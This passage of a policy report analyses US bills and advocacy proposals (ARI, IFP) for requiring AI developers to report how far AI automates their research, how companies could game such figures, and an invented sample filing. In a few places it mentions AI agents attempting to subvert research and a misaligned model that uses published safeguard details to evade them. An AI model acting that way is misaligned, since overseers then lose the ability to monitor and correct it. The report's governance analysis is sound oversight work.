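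The July version covers fewer subjects, and Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI's response is titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). But the new override has no expiry date, so in that respect it is stronger than the three-year version.

The FRONTIER Act does not delay its override of state law, so the override would apparently apply from enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channels for summaries and incident reports, and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own versions of these duties.

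Research automation could also end up overseen by neither the federal government nor the states. New York's new office would have to justify questions about automated research by connecting them to catastrophic risk, and the override would forbid questions justified that way. A state could try to ask about automation for another reason, such as its effect on jobs, but it would need a different legal basis.

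Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so state protections would probably survive, but they would be less useful if they covered only reports of violations of duties that the state could no longer enforce. The AI Incident Reporting Act contains no general override of state law, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June, the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

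### After the November elections

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then. The FRONTIER Act has the widest support of the four proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Moran was the only sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act when LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) recorded its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the summer. He has since become a co-chair of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may help him attract co-sponsors.

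The Democrats' victory has already changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill she outlined on 19 November would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She had not published the bill text by late November.

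The text will have to say when the new requirements begin. If they began only once AI was building new models "with little human involvement", as Lau and colleagues put it, a company whose researchers still supervised their agents could say it had nothing to disclose. The government would then miss the period when supervision was declining, unless the requirements also covered earlier stages of automation.

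Crowell & Moring describe plans from two other Democrats. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require companies to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", and Representative Ro Khanna intends to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. To enforce Khanna's ban, the government would need to know which unreleased models had that ability, and it currently has no routine way to find out.

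Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the bill with the most active push for a vote before January, would do little to help the government see AI research automation. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill would therefore not cover a model that a company used only for its own research.

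Democrats will not be able to pass a law alone in 2027. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. This makes Obernolte's support more valuable than it might seem given the new majorities.

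## Two proposals for reporting on research automation itself

None of the bills with public text would require companies to report regularly on how much of their research AI does. In 2026, two US organisations proposed ways to get this information. The October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require large developers to send the government confidential figures every quarter. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants much of the same information to be public, but its August plan would let companies choose whether to publish most of it.

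### Confidential filings every quarter

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* models its proposal on financial regulation. A company listed on a US stock exchange files a quarterly report, the 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and an 8-K when something important happens between quarters. ARI proposes that AI developers file figures on research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

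The filings are part of a larger plan in which the government sets minimum safety standards, examines whether companies meet them and updates them on a fixed schedule. The plan works only if AI improves slowly enough for the updates to keep up. If the government revised its standards every two years and automation made progress ten times as fast, companies would make as much progress between revisions as they previously would have made in 20 years. ARI wants officials to get warning from the filings before that happens.

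ARI also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a government that waits will find it harder to set up a reporting system. It adds that the filings would provide evidence on whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls, although Toner and colleagues doubted that more data would settle the question.

The duty would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's law, the plan has no revenue test. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly because better training methods let smaller models catch up with larger ones.

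The figures would cover four broad categories of work, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI names these measures:

- the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each category;
- the share of the AI's autonomous output that a person examined;
- the state of human review, judged against a fixed test of meaningful oversight;
- the company's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, but only as a supplement.

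ARI prefers the share of computing power to such estimates because an auditor can check it. But the share depends on what counts as autonomous. Suppose a company uses a million hours of chip time on experiments in one quarter. Agents write and run the code for 700,000 of those hours, but they choose the experiment for only 100,000. The company could report 70% or 10%. ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to define "autonomous" before it could compare two companies.

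Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, discuss how to verify a related figure, the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. Companies would log every job, including the type of work, the user, the chips and the model. Dean and Larsen think this basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to game the figures. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. ARI's filings might create less pressure to cheat, since they would not in themselves limit anyone's research. But Dean and Larsen's example log does not record whether a person or an agent designed the job, so a company would have to add that entry.

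ARI's oversight test has four conditions: people can and do intervene before the AI's output enters other research, a supervisor has time to assess each action properly, she has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and the review rules keep people in control of its decisions. The time condition makes it harder to pass off cursory approval as oversight. A supervisor who approves 240 changes in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, so her company could fail the test even if it truthfully reported that a person examined 100% of them.

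### When a company would have to report early

ARI's blueprint sets no numerical threshold for a material shift. The SEC's rule for cybersecurity incidents, which has the same four-day deadline, leaves that judgement to the company. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a listed company must disclose an incident it determines is material to investors. ARI's deadline would run from the discovery of the shift, which leaves less time to deliberate, but a company could still argue that the shift was too small to count.

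Under ARI's proposal, a company that raised its model's share of all experiments from 10% to 90% would almost certainly have to report early, even if the model had gained no new ability. The AI Incident Reporting Act might not require a report in that case. But ARI's material-change reports concern gains in automation and any safety measures those gains have triggered. If automation stayed the same and reviewers began checking a tenth of the agents' work instead of half, the government might not find out until the next quarterly filing.

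### What the government would do with the filings

The filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get an annual report that combines the companies' data, and summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the others.

If a filing raised concerns, the government could inspect the company's internal records itself or send an accredited private verifier. The findings could lead to stricter reporting duties for that company, help determine whether it follows its own safety framework, and influence the next set of standards. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records. ARI would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone.

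At first, only the government would examine developers' safety practices, because ARI sees no healthy market for independent verifiers. A permanent team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer. If enough private verifiers later met the government's criteria, they could take on part of the work. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

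*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that ARI's plan arrived while Jay Clayton's task force was working out the government's relationship with developers. By then, Clayton was more open to new duties for developers than his first comments had suggested. The task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), but Clayton was talking about incidents, such as Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Reports of such incidents would not show how much research the agents do.

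### Publication by choice

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out IFP's approach in 23 recommendations, the first two on transparency. It divides the information that governments and the public need into five categories. The last column of the table gives the closest match for each in ARI's plan.

| Category | Examples | How IFP would obtain it | Closest match in ARI's plan |
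|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities and the science of AI | Internal models' results on long or messy tasks; how much each training method adds to progress | Voluntary publication | Published test results for released models |
| Abilities needed for AI research | Tests of engineering, running experiments and setting strategy | Voluntary publication | Test methods and thresholds in each company's safety framework |
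| Companies' research automation | Staffing; computing use; tasks given to AI; frequency of human review; gap between internal and public models | Voluntary publication | Confidential filings on computing use and human review |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks; how companies apply them; what has gone wrong | Law | Published frameworks and compulsory incident reports |
| Model behaviour specifications | The values and rules that a company trains its model to follow | Law | None named |

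IFP asks for more than ARI does in the first three categories. For example, it wants companies to break down their progress by cause, such as better algorithms, better data or more training, and to publish researchers' impressions of the work.

IFP would get this information by reviving an older norm of companies publishing technical details of their research. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information about the design, training and data of GPT-3. In 2022 Google published scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities depend on its design, data and the computing power used to train it. IFP wants employees of frontier companies to press their leaders to publish such details again, and to work for a wider norm through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

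IFP expects objections about trade secrets and competition with China. It replies that most frontier companies in both countries probably already understand the general science, so publishing it would be unlikely to change who is ahead. For facts about a particular company's automation, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some recent breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies do not know about.

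The reply about general science is plausible for broad scaling laws but weaker for the causes of recent progress, because a company that has found an unusually productive training method may not know whether its rivals have found it too. The public-interest argument is more persuasive, but it is a better argument for a legal duty than for voluntary publication. A company deciding for itself will consider its commercial interest first, and it is not obliged to give the public interest as much weight as IFP does.

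IFP nevertheless recommends against legal mandates for the first three categories. It gives no separate reason for this, but the position fits the five criteria it uses for "low-regret" policy, meaning policy worth having even if the feared risks never appear. Such policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
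- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

IFP thinks the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act already contain effective provisions on risk management, incidents and whistleblowers. Only model behaviour specifications would need a new bill. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs, so a law requiring publication would mainly affect companies that do not, and it would stop any company from withdrawing its specification later. A government could then compare how an agent behaved during research with how its developer meant it to behave.

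### Where the two plans part

Suppose a developer lets its agents choose their own experiments, and the share of its computing power used for autonomous work rises from 10% to 50% in two weeks without anything going wrong. Under ARI's plan, the government would know within days, but the public might learn only that the industry average had risen. Under IFP's plan, everyone would know if the company published the figure. If it didn't, officials might never find out.

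The plans differ over compulsion partly because ARI and IFP worry about different abuses. IFP fears that officials will misuse a new regulatory apparatus. ARI is concerned that officials already intervene without one, and claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, adds that the administration is developing its own framework out of public view. ARI would tie the government's powers to criteria in a statute, and an emergency order to halt a company's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits address much of IFP's concern, though they would not stop officials from leaking a filing or using it selectively.

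If companies published their figures, researchers outside government could examine them and challenge the official interpretation, which confidential filings would not allow. METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether "less than two" was a fair summary shows how much that can matter. But rivals would read the figures too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies race to develop a technology that could ruin them both. When the companies trust each other only moderately, faster news of a rival's actions can make things worse, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. If the news travels faster still, both can safely stop early. The model concerns news that a rival has stopped racing, so it applies to published metrics only if they would reveal that. It suggests that publishing slightly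 more information slightly sooner is not always safer.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed IFP's recommendations. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake or sophisticated instruments, and wrote that proposals like IFP's would help supply both. He did not discuss whether the law should require any of the metrics.

OpenAI wants the law to require public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which combines IFP's preference for public disclosure with ARI's preference for mandatory reporting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company as saying that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient". Most of what IFP would put into law covers those three subjects.

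### What ARI's plan needs from the government

If ARI's rules covered five developers, the government would receive 20 regular filings a year, which a small office could read. Checking them would be much harder. An examiner would have to sample jobs from a company's logs and determine whether an agent really chose the experiment and whether the reviewer understood what they approved. ARI accepts that this needs dedicated funding and special authority to hire experts, and it leaves open whether the Commerce Department or several agencies would do the work.

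IFP, which earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and expects that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more. An agency without such resources might accept the 10% figure in the earlier example when 70% was the better description.

Filings would have some value even if nobody read them, because companies would have to measure their automation consistently and keep records that an investigator could later use to reconstruct what had changed and when. Executives would also consider their claims more carefully if knowingly false ones carried a penalty. But filings that nobody can interpret would not provide early warning, which is ARI's main reason for requiring them.

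Another objection to compulsory schemes is their cost to small companies. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture" after Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the makers of small custom models cannot. This criticism has less force against ARI's plan, because a company that adapts a small model for business customers would fall far below both thresholds. The criticism could still apply to a new competitor that had just crossed them.

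### What IFP's plan needs from the companies

Company disclosures soon after IFP's report were somewhat encouraging for its proposal. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published its figures on agents, and Anthropic had published measurements of AI-led research, oversight and computing use. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

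Anthropic's redactions to METR's published study are less encouraging. According to thezvi, they included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. IFP wants companies to publish what drives their progress, but Anthropic, a relatively open company, has already declined to do so for fear of helping other developers go faster. IFP's exception for sensitive breakthroughs would also let other companies refuse without openly rejecting the norm.

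The history IFP cites can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI and Google published detailed research without a legal duty, but companies stopped publishing much of it as the technology became more valuable. If research automation makes secrecy more valuable still, a revived publication norm may fail when governments need it most. Voluntary publication also conflicts with IFP's own criterion about cautious companies, because rivals can learn from a company that publishes while revealing nothing themselves. A duty on every frontier developer would avoid that disadvantage. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that common disclosure standards fostered robust securities markets, and they expect standardised AI disclosures to build trust similarly.

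IFP's plans for managing risk make the problem worse. IFP proposes that CAISI set thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power into safety research or products for customers. Officials would need figures on a company's automation to know that it was approaching a threshold, but IFP would leave reporting them voluntary. The company would have most reason to stop publishing them as it got close. IFP would also place CAISI staff inside frontier companies, which could fill part of this gap, but it is unclear whether a company could refuse them.

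Amodei reached a similar conclusion about voluntary commitments. In a 30 November essay quoted by Axios, he wrote of his own proposals that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He did not endorse ARI's filings, but his argument applies to metrics as well as audits.

IFP's compulsory measures may have better political prospects than ARI's. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reporting could win enough votes to override a presidential veto. He thinks a strong standalone AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be very difficult at current levels of concern. Quarterly reports on research automation are not among the measures he expects to win veto-proof majorities, so ARI's proposal may need the president's support or a place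 in a larger bill that the president is unwilling to veto.

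## How a reporting duty could backfire and how to design against it

Passing a reporting law would not guarantee that officials learn anything from it. Companies might stop talking to them informally, arrange their figures to look good, or send accurate filings to an office where nobody can interpret them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these dangers but still favours reporting. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the paper partly reflects a developer's concerns.

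### Lawyers and informal sharing

Suppose an official at CAISI hears that a company's agents have begun choosing their own experiments. She phones a researcher at the company, who gives her a rough figure and admits that nobody has measured it properly. Under a reporting law, the researcher might have to refer the question to the company's lawyers, because an offhand figure could contradict the last filing. The official would then wait three weeks for an answer that was precise but covered less than she had asked.

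Toner and colleagues suggest in the CSET report that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful about sharing information informally, for example by giving their legal teams more say. Some workshop attendees with government experience had praised companies' willingness to share information this way. These attendees probably knew the informal sharing well, but the effect of legal requirements on it is a prediction, and the report gives no example of a disclosure law that ended such sharing.

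Recent US experience gives the prediction little support. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their voluntary testing agreements seven months after the Commerce Department's compulsory survey, and three more developers signed theirs four months after California's reporting law took effect. A mandate evidently doesn't have to end voluntary cooperation. But the companies may have signed partly to prevent stricter rules, and researchers may still have become more guarded on the phone, which is much harder to observe than a signed agreement.

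Informal sharing also has faults that a reporting duty could fix. It lets the company decide when to tell a government and whom to tell, as OpenAI's late email in the Medicare case showed.

Aviation has combined compulsory and voluntary reporting for about fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. A year later it had NASA collect the reports instead, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

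Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns from the reports. Airlines are legally required to notify investigators of accidents, and pilots have continued to volunteer reports while that requirement has been in place.

This anonymity would not carry over to frontier AI. Removing a name hides one pilot among many thousands, but a report that mentions 30,000 agents could come from only a few companies. Kolt and colleagues similarly note that the details of safety tests can identify the developer. Also, a pilot's report admits a mistake, whereas a developer's would describe its own policy.

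NASA's separation from the FAA is easier to copy. One office could receive the compulsory filings while CAISI, with no power to punish anyone, continued to test models and talk to researchers. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. Companies would report to the Under Secretary of Commerce, while the Attorney General would enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). With separate offices, though, an official in one may not hear what a colleague in the other already knows.

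US cybersecurity law gives companies more legal protection if they report an incident promptly than if they wait, so their lawyers have a reason to recommend disclosure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, opponents cannot use it as evidence in a lawsuit, and regulators generally cannot base a penalty on information they learned only from it. If a company does not report, CISA can subpoena it and pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

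The comparison with AI fails because a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of someone else's crime, while an AI developer would be reporting its own decisions. Protecting a victim does the public little harm. But if an AI developer disclosed that nobody reviewed its agents' changes to training code, a complete ban on using the filing could shield the practice the law was meant to reveal.

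ARI's weaker protection, which covers only the truthful disclosure, suits AI research better than the cybersecurity rule does. But company lawyers would know that a candid statement could lead to an inspection, so they would still be somewhat cautious.

The SEC's 2023 rule that listed companies disclose material cybersecurity incidents within four business days is a public test of the argument. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) argues that the rule seems to have worked, because disclosures are now timelier and easier to compare. It gives some of the credit to strong enforcement and to guidance the SEC had issued since 2011, but it offers no measured comparison. The rule also had early problems. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies not to use the new heading for incidents they had not found to be material, evidently because some lawyers had responded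 to the rule by disclosing too much.

Excessive reporting would be less of a problem if only five developers had to file. The larger difference is that securities filings are written for investors. Information is material under securities law if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and an investor might welcome a fall in human review because it saves money. The filings are also public, so a company has to consider what rivals will learn from them.

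A duty to report material events also does not ensure that companies write about risk. The Social Science Research Council counted 7,856 AI-related event filings by US public companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters such as licensing deals and financial results. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google together made 56 of the filings (0.7%). The Council had not yet analysed the full text of the filings, so some may discuss risks further down.

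A legal duty did not clearly end candour in any of these systems, but aviation and cybersecurity law both used legal protection to secure it. A law on research automation could do the same for first notices by letting a company phone in a rough figure, treating that figure as provisional and allowing corrections without penalty. The drawback is that officials would sometimes act on figures that turned out to be wrong.

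### Metrics that go out of date

Toner and colleagues also worry that a law could lock in today's questions. If Congress had legislated in early 2025, it might well have required companies to report the share of code that AI writes, which already has little room to rise. Benchmarks become outdated just as fast. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but notes that the best models may already be close to the maximum on both.

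A law could also pass before good metrics exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that still have to be invented and expects the work to take several years.

ARI would put broad categories of research in the statute and leave the measurement rules to an agency, which could revise them on a schedule. After each revision, new figures would not be directly comparable with earlier ones unless companies reported both the old and new measures for a while. If a company's automated share was 40% under the old definition and 55% under the new one in the same quarter, an analyst could tell that the 15-point difference came from the definition. The company would have to keep two sets of records during the overlap.

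Delegation can also be slow. Congress passed the cyber-incident law in March 2022, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules. To save time, an agency could publish guidance first, as the SEC did, so companies could try out the metrics before they became mandatory. Another risk is that an agency under political pressure could drop an awkward metric without a vote in Congress.

### Managing the number, or not measuring it

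If a reported figure has consequences, a company can improve it without improving the oversight it is meant to measure. Suppose a developer's AI agents make 1,000 changes to its training code in a quarter, and people review 500 of them, or 50%. If the company merges the 500 unreviewed changes into 50 large ones, the reviewed share rises to 91% (500 of 550), even though people have read no more code. Counting reviewed lines instead of reviewed changes would prevent this, but it wouldn't show how carefully people read them.

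A company can also avoid having bad results to report by not looking for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. California's law has this weakness because it requires a company to give the state summaries only of assessments it has made. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a milder version of the problem. Its clause on automated research, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the implications could be serious. A company that never investigated them could more easily deny such a belief.

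The remedy is to require a minimum set of measurements, along with the records behind them. Chan and colleagues stress that their metrics work best in combination, and some pairs are hard to manipulate together. For example, if a company weakened its monitoring to record fewer sabotage attempts, it would also catch fewer of the attempts that testers had planted. However, compulsory measurement costs money and takes research time, and a company free to choose its own test might find a better one.

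Companies could also exploit the timing of reports. The Social Science Research Council notes that fixed reporting dates encourage companies to plan decisions around the financial calendar. A developer could give its agents new powers the day after a quarter ended and have three months before the next figures were due. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting how much computing goes to internal models, averaged over the month before publication. A company that knew the month in advance could reduce its internal use for that month. An average over the whole quarter would be harder to manipulate, especially if large changes also triggered an early report.

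Audits make these tricks riskier, but an auditor can be too close to its client. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, check every year whether the auditing industry was still independent. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also give licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over harms connected with what they assess, with a narrow exception for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Immunity might attract firms to a new and risky business, but ARI would allow only limited protection, and only while the government examined the same subject itself. It argues that once the public depends on private verifiers, they should be liable for their own negligence.

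### Secrets that escape

A rival or foreign intelligence service that read a filing on research automation would learn which methods were working and how much computing power supported them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that publicly reporting a large shift of computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automation. A misaligned model might also use published details of a company's safeguards to evade them.

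Confidential filings could still be stolen from the agency that stores them. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and traders profited from company announcements that were not yet public. An agency that held every frontier developer's secrets would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

The usual solution is to give the government the details and the public a summary. Kolt and colleagues would also limit sharing within government, so that a filing on dangerous capabilities might go to some agencies but not others. Under either arrangement, outsiders cannot challenge details withheld from them. METR could dispute Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" only because it had seen the private report. The public summary should therefore include enough to reveal a serious deterioration in human oversight, even if it omits nearly everything about computing. Some facts,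 such as the relationship between an internal model and a public one, could be published after a delay.

Publishing only industry-wide totals doesn't fully protect individual companies' figures, because each company can subtract its own. If five developers spend an average of 34% of their research computing on autonomous work, their shares add up to 170 points, so a developer whose own share is 20% can work out that the other four average 37.5%. With only two companies, each would know the other's figure exactly. Publishing a range, such as "30–40%", would reveal less, but it would also hide small changes from the public.

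### An agency that cannot read the filings

Checking a single line of the quarterly filings could occupy a whole team. Suppose a company claims that people meaningfully reviewed half of its agents' changes. To estimate the true share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an examiner would need a random sample of about 385 changes. At two hours each, that would take 770 hours. Five developers would send 20 filings a year, so checking this line in all of them would take 15,400 hours, or roughly nine full-time examiners.

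Proposals for CAISI's budget suggest that the funding it needs is politically feasible. IFP notes that the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended $50–100 million a year, a range that includes IFP's own minimum. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year. Even if a bill authorises the money, Congress has to appropriate it separately.

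Hiring is a harder problem because the people best able to read these filings mostly work for the companies that would write them. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. It would also rotate examination teams and restrict moves between examiner and developer jobs, which would protect examiners' independence but make their jobs less attractive. Even if private verifiers later did most of the work, the government would keep doing some examinations of every type so its staff could still judge the verifiers' work.

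If a new office waited until it was fully staffed to collect any data, nobody could later reconstruct a reliable baseline for the missing years. It could instead start with a few items it can check and add others as it hires people.

### Filings that reassure too much

A complete, punctual filing can lead an official to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. She might stop asking questions because a company has written "low risk" on a form. The Social Science Research Council cites an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. Much of the language that had become standard gave investors little information, and SEC staff kept writing to companies to ask for specifics.

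Chan and colleagues mention a related danger, that believing progress on safety is adequate could encourage people to take more risks. They are discussing research that advances safety, but a reassuring report could have the same effect even if safety research had not advanced.

It would help to require each company to give a range for every estimate, state what it had not measured and name an executive who answers for the filing. ARI would also not treat passing an examination as legal immunity or as evidence that a company had behaved properly. Companies would then have more reason to oppose the law, because they would pay for examinations without gaining any defence in court.

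### Coverage and expiry

Most of the proposals cover only the largest developers, which keeps the burden off small companies and the number of filings manageable. But they miss developers just below the threshold, and this gap could grow as smaller models catch up. The agency would therefore need authority to lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act does not give.

An expiry date forces Congress to decide whether a scheme is worth keeping. ARI's plan would stagger reviews of its different parts over the later years, and the GAO would examine each part before the nine years ended. But laws can also lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired during a budget dispute in October 2025 and wasn't restored until November. A similar gap in a reporting law could interrupt the data and make companies afraid to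 talk informally. Congress could reduce the harm by keeping past filings confidential permanently, even if the duty to file expired.

### One company's filing

The table shows a filing for April to June 2027 by Larkfield AI, an invented developer. The form, figures and triggers are illustrative and draw on the metrics and proposals described earlier. The form also requires an early report if human review falls, which ARI's plan does not.

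| Line | Last quarter | This quarter | Who sees it | Early report due if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research computing used for experiments that agents chose | 11% | 18% | Regulator; public sees a yearly industry range | Two-week average is 10 points above the last filing |
| 2. Research computing used for experiments that people chose and agents ran | 55% | 57% | Regulator; public sees a yearly industry range | No trigger |
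| 3. Lines of changed training code that a human expert reviewed | 74% | 61% | Regulator and public | Two-week average is 10 points below the last filing |
| 4. Planted flaws that monitors or reviewers caught | 47 of 60 | 43 of 60 | Regulator and CAISI see the methods; public sees the result | Fewer than half caught |
| 5. Largest experiment that agents may start without approval | 1,000 chip-hours | 20,000 chip-hours | Regulator and CAISI; public sees a one-sentence summary | Agents may start a full training run or change their own monitoring |
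| 6. Attempts by agents to subvert research | 2, neither serious | 3, none serious | Regulator and CAISI see the details; public sees the number | Any serious attempt |
| 7. Best internal model | Same as public model | New model in use since 3 May | Regulator and CAISI; public after release or six months | Staff gain access to a much more capable model |
| 8. Company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research | 1.5 times (range 1.2–2.0) | 1.7 times (range 1.3–2.4) | Regulator; public sees a yearly industry range | No trigger, because the figure is an estimate |
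| 9. What the company did not measure | Nothing listed | Agents run by two outside contractors | Regulator | No trigger |

Larkfield must file early reports within four business days, or within 72 hours for a serious attempt at subversion. It must therefore report the new model on line 7 by 7 May.

On 13 May, six weeks into the quarter, Larkfield lets its agents start much larger experiments. The share of computing in line 1 jumps from 11% to 24% and stays there for the remaining seven weeks. If each week counts equally, the quarterly average is (6 × 11 + 7 × 24) / 13, or 18%. That is seven points above the 11% in the previous filing, so a trigger based on quarterly averages would miss the jump. The two-week average crosses the 21% trigger after eleven days.

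Human review falls from 74% to 50% at the same time, because the agents produce more code than the reviewers can read. This gives the 61% average in line 3, and the two-week average crosses its trigger after six days. The regulator would know of both changes before the end of May. If it relied on regular filings due 30 days after the quarter ended, it would have to wait until 30 July.

The regulator could then phone Larkfield to ask what happened on 13 May. The company's first answer should be provisional, like a first notice, or its lawyers will want to draft it.

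The drop in line 4 may be luck. The share of planted flaws caught fell from 78% (47 of 60) to 72% (43 of 60), but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. The regulator could ask for more planted flaws next time. Line 9 may deserve more attention, because work that Larkfield gives to contractors could make every other line look better than it should.

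A rival that reads the public tier would learn that Larkfield's reviewers were falling behind, but not how the company divides its computing power. The disclosure might embarrass Larkfield, which is part of the purpose.

The form could also use two triggers from the bill text in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*: unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model.

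### The proposals side by side

ARI's plan is the only one in the table with all seven design choices, but it is the furthest from becoming law. Under existing law, New York's new office could come closest to including all seven because it can write additional reporting rules, though the state has no audit requirement. Combining the federal bills would fill several of their gaps. For example, the FRONTIER Act has outside verifiers but no known limit on using filings for enforcement, while the AI Incident Reporting Act has that limit but doesn't require regular filings. A dash in the table means no known provision.

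| | Two tiers | Industry-wide figures | Agency can revise what companies report | Limits on use in enforcement | Outside check | Coverage | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Incidents only | No; state recommends changes to definitions | — | — | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | — |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Possible in yearly report from 2028 | Yes, by rulemaking | — | — | Same | — |
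| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | — | — | — | Yearly audit from 2028 | Same | — |
| EU code of practice | Detail to AI Office | — | — | — | Commission can request information and access | Signatories with systemic-risk models | — |
| US survey, 2024 | No; answers secret | — | Yes, in each survey | — | Inspections and sworn testimony | Companies that the Commerce Department identified | Underlying law needs renewal |
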